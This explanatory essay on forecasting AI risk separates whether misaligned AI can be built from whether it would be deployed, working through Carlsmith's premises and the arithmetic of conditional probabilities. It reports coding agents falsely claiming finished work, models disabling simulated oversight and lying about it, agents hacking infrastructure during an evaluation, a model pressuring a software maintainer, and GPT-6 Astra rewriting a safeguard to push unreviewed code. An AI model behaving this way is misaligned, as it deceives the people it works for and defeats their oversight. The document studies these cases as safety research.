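# Could misaligned AI be built, and would it be deployed? Assessing the two questions separately

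## Two questions inside one forecast

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned if it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Forecasts that misaligned AI will cause harm rest on two claims. The technical claim is that developers can build such systems and will find them easier to build than well-aligned systems of equal ability. The institutional claim is that companies or governments will deploy them. People often combine the two claims and give a single probability, although either could be true without the other.

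Coding agents provide an everyday example of misalignment. These AI systems edit files and run commands by themselves, then give the developer a written report of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose server failed because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the server needed them. The developer restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer complained. The code had been discarding every database command it should have run, because each one began with a comment. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports sampled from real working sessions against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent).

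The database episode may not count as misalignment under a strict definition, since the agent may simply have misjudged its own code. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives rather than by incompetence. A trading system that tries to make money but picks a share that falls has failed, but it is not misaligned in this sense. Carlsmith admits that the two are often hard to tell apart.

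Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a test that makes plain error a weaker explanation. They gave twelve models collections of files to review, each small enough for the model to take in at once, then asked the agents how they had scoped the review and compared the answers with the logs. Across 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unread 67.9 per cent of the time. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, although the agent's own record already contained evidence of it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. These results establish a steady pattern that no developer asked for, which is enough for misalignment in the broad sense. They do not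 reveal a hidden goal, since Smyth and colleagues infer nothing about intent and an agent can lose track of what it has read.

AI agents sometimes report success when the state of the system contradicts them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found rates of this behaviour from 13 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. Such a wide range suggests that the technology does not inevitably produce it.

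CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, places misalignment on a spectrum that starts with simple unreliability. Models further along exploit loopholes or conceal information because doing so advances some objective. A model at the far end would have a lasting aim incompatible with human safety or control, but current studies have not shown that any leading model in use has one.

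### The technical question and the institutional question

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, would sometimes falsely claim to have finished very hard or impossible tasks. Codex stayed on the market, and Smyth and colleagues used it to run OpenAI's models in their tests. This raises two separate questions, whether OpenAI could have built an equally able agent that describes its work accurately, and why a company would sell one that does not.

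Technical feasibility is whether a system of a given kind can be built with available methods and money, regardless of who wants it. Misaligned AI is feasible in this sense, since a researcher can deliberately train a model to misbehave. A forecaster also needs to know whether a misaligned system is easier to build than an aligned one of equal ability. If it is, developers who aim only for ability will tend to build misaligned systems unintentionally.

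Deployment incentives are the gains and losses that push an organisation towards or away from using a system. Profit, military advantage and the wish to be early favour deployment. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and lost customers discourages it. The 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, for example, cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. An organisation can also deploy a misaligned system in good faith because its tests missed the fault, so answering yes to the institutional question does not necessarily imply recklessness.

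Carlsmith argues that if engineers could not build aircraft that reliably stay in the air, we should expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, if developers cannot give a household cleaning robot the right objectives, the likely result is a robot that nobody can sell at a profit, rather than many robots killing people's cats. The answer to the technical question is yes in these cases, because the unsafe product is much easier to build than the safe one, but the answer to the institutional question is still no. This reasoning depends on someone noticing the fault before the product is in wide use, and a coding agent that convincingly reports success can look better than it is.

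A manufacturer might sell a portable heater that catches fire when a curtain falls across it, even though a switch costing a few cents would cut the power in time. It leaves the switch out because customers compare prices in the shop and cannot see inside the casing. A safe heater would not be hard to build, but the dangerous one is sold anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this corporate indifference, meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. The paper treats misalignment as a cause of risk and indifference as an amplifier, which makes harm from any cause more likely and more severe.

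Coding agents may be heading for the same position as the heater. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares an agent's report with its log and flags claims that the log does not support. It scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that averages a detector's performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The detector costs money to run because it uses a leading AI model, and it catches false reports without making agents less likely to write them. It is still a usable partial remedy, and whether it is run on every report depends on whether vendors will pay for it.

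### Why assessors keep the questions apart

The two questions require different evidence. Any well-equipped laboratory can repeat a file-review test and learn something about models, but an assessor can infer very little from the result about whether a company's managers would delay a launch because of it. To judge that, the assessor needs organisations' records, including past release decisions, published policies, incident reports, and what managers knew and when.

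Some studies therefore address only one of the two questions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews experiments on models for evidence of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It identifies the properties of models that would make this possible, then scores existing experiments on whether they measure the property they claim to, cover it adequately, and produce results that would hold outside the test. It judges the plausibility of loss of control to be weak on present evidence, but adds that this reflects an immature science of evaluation and does not show that the risk is low.

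*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It sets aside a model's abilities and tendencies, because researchers still understand so little about how these contribute to loss of control, and concentrates on how the model is deployed: the setting and purpose of its use, the resources it can access, and the actions it is allowed to take. A ministry can decide today, without waiting for experiments on models to settle anything, that an AI system in a power station may read data but not issue commands.

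The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by over 100 experts, distinguishes the two questions. It holds that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to cause harm. It traces much of the disagreement among experts to these same factors. Two forecasters can therefore give the same overall risk for opposite reasons. One thinks that training is nearly certain to produce misaligned systems but that companies will mostly hold them back. The other thinks that engineers will probably avoid building misaligned systems but that companies would probably deploy any that were built. A new training method that works should change the first forecaster's estimate much more than the second's.

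The two questions also require different expertise. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether an experiment shows a learned tendency or an artefact of the test. Economists, lawyers and historians of industry can better judge how a firm with a rival close behind treats a warning from its own safety staff. Few people are good at both, and readers can't tell from a single combined estimate which part falls outside the forecaster's expertise.

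The two problems also need different remedies. Stix and colleagues list governance measures, such as policies on acceptable deployments and emergency response plans, separately from technical ones, such as testing before deployment and close monitoring afterwards. Better training methods do little good if no firm will pay for them, and if nobody knows how to build an aligned system, a law requiring one can only keep products off the market.

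Separating the two questions is useful, but they are not fully independent. Companies choose what to reward in training with customers in mind, so incentives also affect the technical question of whether misaligned AI could be built.

### Three meanings of "misalignment will occur"

People who say that misalignment will occur may mean that a misaligned model will exist in a laboratory, that a misaligned system will be in use with real work depending on it, or that one will do serious harm. The first has already happened. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done.

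Definitions of serious harm vary enormously. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Carlsmith uses a threshold of $1 trillion, a thousand times higher, for the high-impact failures in one step of a longer argument. Stix and colleagues instead grade severity, from a "deviation" that is fairly easy to contain, through damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to human extinction.

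The Californian law also separates laboratory findings from events in the world. It counts a model's deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring as a critical safety incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a separate type of incident.

Below, "misalignment will occur" has the middle meaning, that a misaligned system is in use, unless a laboratory model or serious harm is specified instead. Mild misalignment counts, and coding agents that show it are already in use, so a forecast in this sense is informative only if it also specifies the behaviour and the kind of system.

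An AI system that is still being tested can affect the outside world. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents that should have run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game one of OpenAI's evaluations. Nobody had decided to give the agents that influence, a situation Carlsmith had already called "unintentional deployment".

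### Terms

*Deployment* means giving a system real influence outside testing, including influence through people who follow its instructions. *External release* makes a model available to customers or the public. *Internal use* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before release or instead of it. Internal use matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer the public. The Californian law, in AGORA's text, defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. It covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this provision exists because risks can emerge from models that only a company's employees use.

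The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with a less aligned one. For example, a coding agent that reports unfinished work may sell less if customers compare it with a rival that always reports success. *Propensity* is how often a model behaves in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that scores well. *Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task, for example by rewriting a program's tests so that it passes them. A model's *chain of thought* is the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, which researchers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make the results unrepresentative of its behaviour in use.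 Bengio and colleagues reproduce passages from the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, that mention that its task might be a test.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which test results call for safeguards, delay or a halt. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and the Californian law requires large developers to write a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests.

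## How risk arguments divide the two questions

Forecasters often estimate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by breaking it into stages and giving each stage a probability. The usual reference point is the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith made public in April 2021. Later authors have restated the argument, divided it into different stages and assigned their own probabilities. It concerns one outcome, an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity.

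### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. They plan with a reasonably accurate understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

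The probability of each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The labels in the table are shorthand.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but which are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 20.8% |
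| High-impact failure: some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 per cent and asks readers to treat it as tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. The note announcing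 the change gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell whether he had become more worried about the technology or about the people using it.

The feasibility figure is the most out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from a careers-advice charity, notes that evidence since these estimates indicates very powerful AI is significantly closer. Treating feasibility as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives an overall risk estimate of 7.9 per cent.

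### Where deployment enters

The feasibility premise is purely technical. It concerns whether anyone will be able to build APS systems, aligned or not, at a bearable cost. The incentives premise is institutional, but it also covers APS systems in general, so a world full of well-aligned ones would satisfy it. Carlsmith's opening statement of the incentives premise refers to incentives to "build and deploy" such systems, while the version to which he assigns a probability of 80 per cent mentions only building them.

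Carlsmith's use of "incentives" depends on what engineers can supply. In his example, if people will buy tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. So an incentive to build APS systems can become an incentive to build misaligned ones even if nobody wants misalignment.

The alignment-difficulty premise covers both whether misaligned AI could be built and whether it would be deployed. Building a misaligned system that nobody would use is easy but irrelevant, so Carlsmith compares aligned systems only with misaligned ones that an organisation might want. He expects full alignment to be very hard with methods like today's, which select systems for their measured behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. He is much less sure that the misaligned alternative would look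 attractive. Ordinary testing should expose many faults, and managers have their own reasons to hold back a doubtful system, which helps bring his figure for the premise down to 40 per cent. An assessor could reach the same figure by giving 80 per cent to "aligned systems are much harder to build" and 50 per cent to "the misaligned ones would still look attractive", or 50 per cent to the first and 80 per cent to the second, so the published number does not distinguish these views.

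The way a system is used also affects the premise. Carlsmith is concerned with *practical* alignment, meaning that a system does not seek power on the inputs it will actually receive. Whether a system meets this standard depends on its objectives, its capabilities and the situations in which people place it. The same model could therefore count as aligned in a company that restricts its permissions and monitors its work, but misaligned in one that does neither. Any estimate of how hard practical alignment is has to include assumptions about the deployer.

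Carlsmith's appendix shows how much his credence in alignment difficulty depends on incentives. It gives a three-premise version of the argument that omits the incentives premise, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. He lowers alignment difficulty from 40 to 35 per cent in this version because a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. Given his 80 per cent credence in strong incentives, the two figures imply a credence in alignment difficulty of only 15 per cent without them (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35), even though the engineering could be identical in both cases.

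The high-impact-failure premise concerns misaligned systems that have already been deployed. Carlsmith gives no separate probability that an organisation will deploy such a system. His 65 per cent for this premise includes that judgement, and reflects his expectation that less responsible actors would go ahead and put pressure on others to follow. The remaining 35 per cent covers several ways of avoiding a high-impact failure: people might respond well to earlier and smaller failures, the systems might be too limited to do so much damage, or the prospect of a trillion-dollar mistake might make organisations careful enough.

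Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for the first four premises multiply to 13.5 per cent. This is his probability that, by 2070, APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, misaligned systems that are attractive to deploy are easier to build than aligned ones, and some misaligned systems in use have done more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. His probability that someone deploys a power-seeking system is higher, because a deployed system that does only $10 billion of damage does not satisfy the fourth premise. Within the scenarios that the argument covers, the table implies that the probability of deployment is at least 13.5 per cent, since every such disaster requires deployment, and at most 20.8 per cent, the product of the first three premises. Neither figure applies to the milder misalignment that coding agents already show.

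Some deployments fall outside the argument. An organisation might deploy a misaligned system by accident, although nobody found it attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post that announced the paper, Carlsmith names incentives and alignment difficulty as the premises most likely to be false if the catastrophe happens anyway. He doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. Still, these premises deal most directly with why people build and use such systems, so an assessor who relies on the six-part structure should expect its largest gaps there.

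### Other ways to cut the argument

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) divides the argument into four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these will develop misaligned goals, some misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, and their power-seeking will end in human disempowerment and catastrophe.

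Hadshar's version separates misalignment from power-seeking, which Carlsmith combines in a single comparison. A system can have the wrong goal without seeking control over anyone, and the evidence for the two differs in kind. Hadshar found strong empirical evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without producing the intended result. She found weaker, more disputable evidence of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. For power-seeking she relied mainly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs, and she judged the case as a whole concerning but inconclusive. A single probability for "misaligned and power-seeking" would obscure which part is well documented and which is speculative.

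Hadshar's breakdown has no claim about incentives or deployment. She includes deployment as a condition when she discusses how specification gaming could cause large-scale harm. The wrong goal would have to be subtle enough that organisations still used the system where the stakes were high, yet extremely different from the intended goal in use. In one of her examples, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. Anyone watching it can see the fault. In another example, a health-care screening system in use in 2019 predicted what patients would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than White patients even where they had more chronic illnesses. Its scores presumably looked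 plausible to the people who relied on them. The training goal was wrong in both cases, but only the screening system had a fault that a buyer could miss when inspecting it. An assessor who estimates only how often training produces a wrong goal would overlook this difference.

80,000 Hours makes a separate claim that people might create power-seeking systems without enough safeguards despite the risks. It suggests that decision-makers may wrongly believe a system is safe, or may dismiss the danger, perhaps because they gain by doing so. This claim comes after the case for danger, so readers come to it asking why anyone would proceed, whereas Carlsmith asks about incentives before he discusses misalignment. The 80,000 Hours version is more useful for forecasting deployment, although it combines creating a system with deploying it and gives no probability for either.

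The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the argument, and his restatement of it introduces a different problem. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he keeps all six premises, in wording that follows Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and labels each one, with names such as "Possibility" and "Alignment Difficulty". He explains in a footnote that he treats the premises as unconditional claims, a change he had also made in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

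The change matters little for Thorstad's purpose. He is arguing against the idea that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whatever their other goals. If all six premises must be true for the argument to work, he only has to undermine one of them and doesn't need to multiply their probabilities.

Thorstad's wording makes it harder for a reader to calculate a probability. His power-seeking premise is that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power, where "such" refers to systems described in the earlier premises. If the reader takes every premise to include the ones before it, Carlsmith's credences become 65, 52, 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and 5.1 per cent, the running products in the table, and the last figure is the overall probability. Multiplying all six would count the earlier premises repeatedly and give 0.0026 per cent, almost 2,000 times too low.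 If the reader instead judges each premise in isolation, multiplication is correct only when the premises are independent. Carlsmith's premises are not independent, as his figures of 40, 35 and 15 per cent for alignment difficulty show.

Thorstad also discusses a smaller argument, one premise of which is that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. He examines three reasons to believe this: developers may reward the wrong thing, goals may misgeneralise, and people may find misaligned goals hard to detect. All three concern the technology, though the difficulty of detection also helps explain how a careful buyer could accept a faulty system. His main objection is that he sees no evidence that misalignment will become severe enough for an AI to accept disempowering humanity in pursuit of its goals. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people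 drink green tea would also be misaligned. This objection challenges the claim that dangerous systems will be developed, but it does not address how an organisation would behave if it had a severely misaligned but profitable one.

Thorstad's 2024 paper gives a reason to ask about organisations. Some mathematical theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the designers of AI systems, and Thorstad objects that they cannot be used to predict what will probably happen given the choices designers will actually make. The same objection applies to any estimate of misalignment that leaves out what developers are trying to sell.

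### The arithmetic of dependent answers

For any two claims A and B, the probability that both are true is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B, or the probability that B is true given that A is true. Using P(B) instead is correct only if B is equally likely whether or not A is true.

Suppose that the future will be one of two worlds, each with probability 0.5. In the calm world, developers have time to test and no rival is close behind. Misaligned systems are the easy product there with probability 0.3, and if they are, developers deploy them with probability 0.2. In the racing world every developer fears being overtaken, and the figures are 0.7 and 0.8. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

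| | Calm world | Racing world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems are the easy product | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Developers deploy them, if they are the easy product | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Suppose a forecaster asks an engineer for the first number and an economist for the second. Each averages over the two worlds and answers 0.5, and the forecaster multiplies the answers to get 0.25. The true joint probability is 0.31, the average of 0.06 and 0.56. Nobody misjudged either world, but the forecaster's result is too low because the economist's average gives the calm world as much weight as the racing one.

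If misaligned systems have turned out to be the easy product, that is evidence that we are in the racing world. The racing world contributes 0.35 (half of 0.7) to the total probability of 0.5, and the calm world contributes 0.15. Given that misaligned systems are the easy product, the probability of being in the racing world is therefore 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. The economist should use these probabilities to weight the deployment figures, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is the correct conditional probability of deployment, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.31 again.

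To reach 0.62, the economist has to estimate how likely companies are to deploy a misaligned system in a world where such systems have become the easy thing to build, not how likely they are to deploy one in general. Estimating this requires some idea of why misaligned systems became easy to build, which is the engineer's subject. The two specialists can still work separately if each gives an answer for each world and the forecaster averages only at the end.

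Dependence can also make the naive product too high. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds. In the first, misaligned systems are common and fail so visibly that customers have grown wary, so the probability of building one is 0.7 and the probability of deploying it is 0.2. In the second, misaligned systems are rare and customers are trusting, so the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The averages are again 0.5 and 0.5 and their product is again 0.25, but the true joint probability is now 0.19 and the conditional probability of deployment is 0.38. Whether 0.25 is too low or too high therefore depends on whether the pressures that produce misaligned systems also lead people to use them, or whether the failures of those systems put people off.

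### Do more stages push the total down?

Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so in principle they already allow for dependence. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that they allow for nearly enough. He thought the danger far greater than Carlsmith did, and part of his criticism was that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities and choose something near the middle at each stage. This error, usually called the multi-stage fallacy, drives the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* stages, which is about 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that the format had produced most of it.

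In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), Max Harms made the same criticism of a five-stage forecast and pointed out that even assigning a probability of 90 per cent to every stage gives only 59 per cent overall.

Soares tested the effect on himself. For the three-premise version, he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He then quickly assigned probabilities to the six premises (85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent), which multiply to 69 per cent. His beliefs had not changed, but answering more questions lowered his estimate by eight points. He considered both estimates too low.

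He explains that a future that has passed the first stage or two probably contains some underlying force that makes the later stages likely too. The two-world method shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each of six stages has probability 0.9 in a bad world and 0.1 in a good world, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each stage then averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 1.6 per cent. The true probability that all six happen is 27 per cent, because the bad world alone contributes half of 0.9⁶. The correct conditional probability is 0.5 for the first stage, 0.82 for the second, 0.89 for the third and just under 0.9 for the rest. A forecaster who assigned 0.5 to every stage out of modesty would be too low on every stage after the first.

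Soares disagrees with Carlsmith about how closely damage and disempowerment are linked. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to disempower everyone, so anyone who assumes such damage should also expect disempowerment. Carlsmith had put the chance of disempowerment, given such damage, at only 40 per cent. In his reply, he was sympathetic to the point and said he had been thinking of revising the figure to reflect a closer link. Raising it to 70 per cent, for instance, would increase his overall estimate from 5 to 9 per cent.

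Carlsmith conceded less about the method itself. He replied that some claims do require many separate things to happen, and that leaving such a claim whole can hide how much it requires. The prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a tiny probability, and splitting it up shows why. He regards three stages as close to the minimum for this subject, since powerful AI must arrive, alignment must be hard, and people must fail to cope. Where a common cause links the stages, he would make that cause a premise. In the example of the calm and racing worlds, the forecaster would first estimate the probability of a race and then answer the other questions separately for each case.

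Carlsmith also questioned how much of the dependence exists in the world. To him, how hard alignment is seems largely unrelated to how well civilisation responds. He places the link in the forecaster's knowledge, because if the pessimists prove right about the first, they become more credible about the second. This is a fair point about the absolute difficulty of alignment, which competition does not change. It applies less well to his own premise, which also requires the misaligned system to be attractive to deploy, because competition affects what managers find attractive.

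Risk arguments also differ over whether catastrophe or survival requires several conditions to hold together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires six conditions together, with a later one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough. Soares argues that survival has its own necessary conditions. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that survival does not strictly require all three, since a less competent community might still solve an easy problem, so the calculation depends on how confident one is that all three are necessary. His reply applies to any list of supposedly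 necessary conditions, including his own list for catastrophe.

Dividing a risk argument into stages does let forecasters find out where they disagree. For Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), the forecasting company Good Judgment put his six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their aggregate answers in May 2023 were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, with an overall estimate of 1 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. They nevertheless gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did, and these multiply to 42 per cent on their figures and 21 per cent on his. After four premises the two are close, at 10.4 and 13.5 per cent. The gap in the overall estimates comes mainly from the last two premises, disempowerment and catastrophe, which multiply to 2 per cent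 for the superforecasters and 38 per cent for Carlsmith.

The two sides nearly agreed on the chance that misaligned systems would be in use and doing enormous damage. They disagreed mainly about whether people could recover from that damage and whether permanently losing control would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith considers substantially ethical. More evidence about training methods or companies' release decisions would do little to settle either disagreement.

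Similar overall estimates can also be informative. In Alignment Newsletter (2021), the researcher Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3 per cent. He later thought it should be nearer 4 because he had set the high-impact-failure premise too low. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the uncertainty they both felt.

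Forecasters can also check a product of stage probabilities against a direct estimate of the conclusion. Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different figure from the one they would have given outright. Multiplying the aggregate answers for the six premises gives about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the group's overall estimate of 1 per cent. If Soares's objection is right, we should expect a gap in this direction, but part of it could come from aggregation, because the aggregates are medians and the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give two stages probabilities of 90 and 40 per cent, 40 and 90 per cent, and 40 and 40 per cent. The median for each stage is 40 per cent, so the product of the medians is 16 per cent, but the median of the forecasters' own products is 36 per cent. Having each forecaster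 make the comparison with their own numbers, as Soares did, avoids this problem.

When the two figures differ, either could be wrong. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft, who had experience in geopolitical forecasting, noted that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and usually lower their estimates when they work through the steps. On that view, the direct estimate may be too high. A forecaster who finds a gap has to check whether the probability given for each stage is conditional on all the earlier stages. For deployment, that means imagining that companies already have a capable misaligned system and no aligned system to match it, and asking what they would do.

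## Evidence on whether misaligned systems can be built

Engineering will partly determine whether companies ever have a capable misaligned system but no equally capable aligned one. People who say that misaligned AI "can be built" may be making any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate production: researchers can make a model misaligned on purpose | One successful demonstration |
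| Ordinary origin: misalignment arises from the training that developers use to make useful products | Unintended behaviour in models that nobody trained to misbehave, ideally with a comparison that isolates the cause |
| Survival: misalignment persists through safety training and testing | The same behaviour in a model that has gone through both |
| Cost: an aligned system of equal ability costs much more to build | Two systems with equal ability and different alignment, and the price of each |

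Carlsmith's alignment-difficulty premise needs something close to the cost claim, but most of the published evidence concerns the weaker ones.

When researchers deliberately train a model to be misaligned, they show only that misalignment can be produced on purpose. They chose the behaviour and the training data, and they could keep trying until the behaviour appeared. Their success doesn't indicate how often developers who are trying to avoid misalignment will produce it anyway. If safety training then fails to remove the planted fault, this shows that planted faults can survive such training, but faults that arise by themselves may be easier or harder to remove.

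### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as broad but uneven, since the same model does much worse on some test questions than on others.

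Zhang and colleagues tested whether different learning schedules, which control how strongly each training step changes the model, would let it learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. They found no strong examples. They also recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question, before the narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions, which may help explain why the damage spreads.

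Researchers choose the narrow examples in these fine-tuning experiments, so the results are mainly evidence about building misaligned AI deliberately. However, the researchers do not control how far the misbehaviour spreads, which suggests that a small fault in ordinary training could do more damage than its size implies. Reward hacking is an obvious candidate, because it is a narrow kind of cheating that training strengthens each time it succeeds. Whether it leads to lying or sabotage in a real product depends on how common the hacks are and on the rest of the training, and a fine-tuning experiment cannot measure either.

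### Misbehaviour in models trained as products

The best evidence that misalignment can arise in ordinary development comes from models that companies trained to be useful. For example, coding agents have given false reports of their work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models, also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

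A more serious incident occurred the same month. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to compromise a real software project and pressure its maintainer. The institute concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm.

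Most unintended behaviour is much milder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to coding agents. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced the next turn of the unaltered conversations, and an AI monitor graded the results. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 per cent) and Sol 73 times (0.135 per cent) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to put urgent changes live from an unreviewed copy of the code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. The monitor found no behaviour in either model that belonged to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI attributes most of the misalignment to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden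 is allowed.

These observations show that unintended behaviour appears in ordinary products, but not what causes it, because a finished model combines several kinds of training. OpenAI came closer to identifying the cause of one related property. During reinforcement learning, Astra became better able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. This ability is not itself misalignment, but it shows that training can produce a property that the developers did not want.

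### GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation

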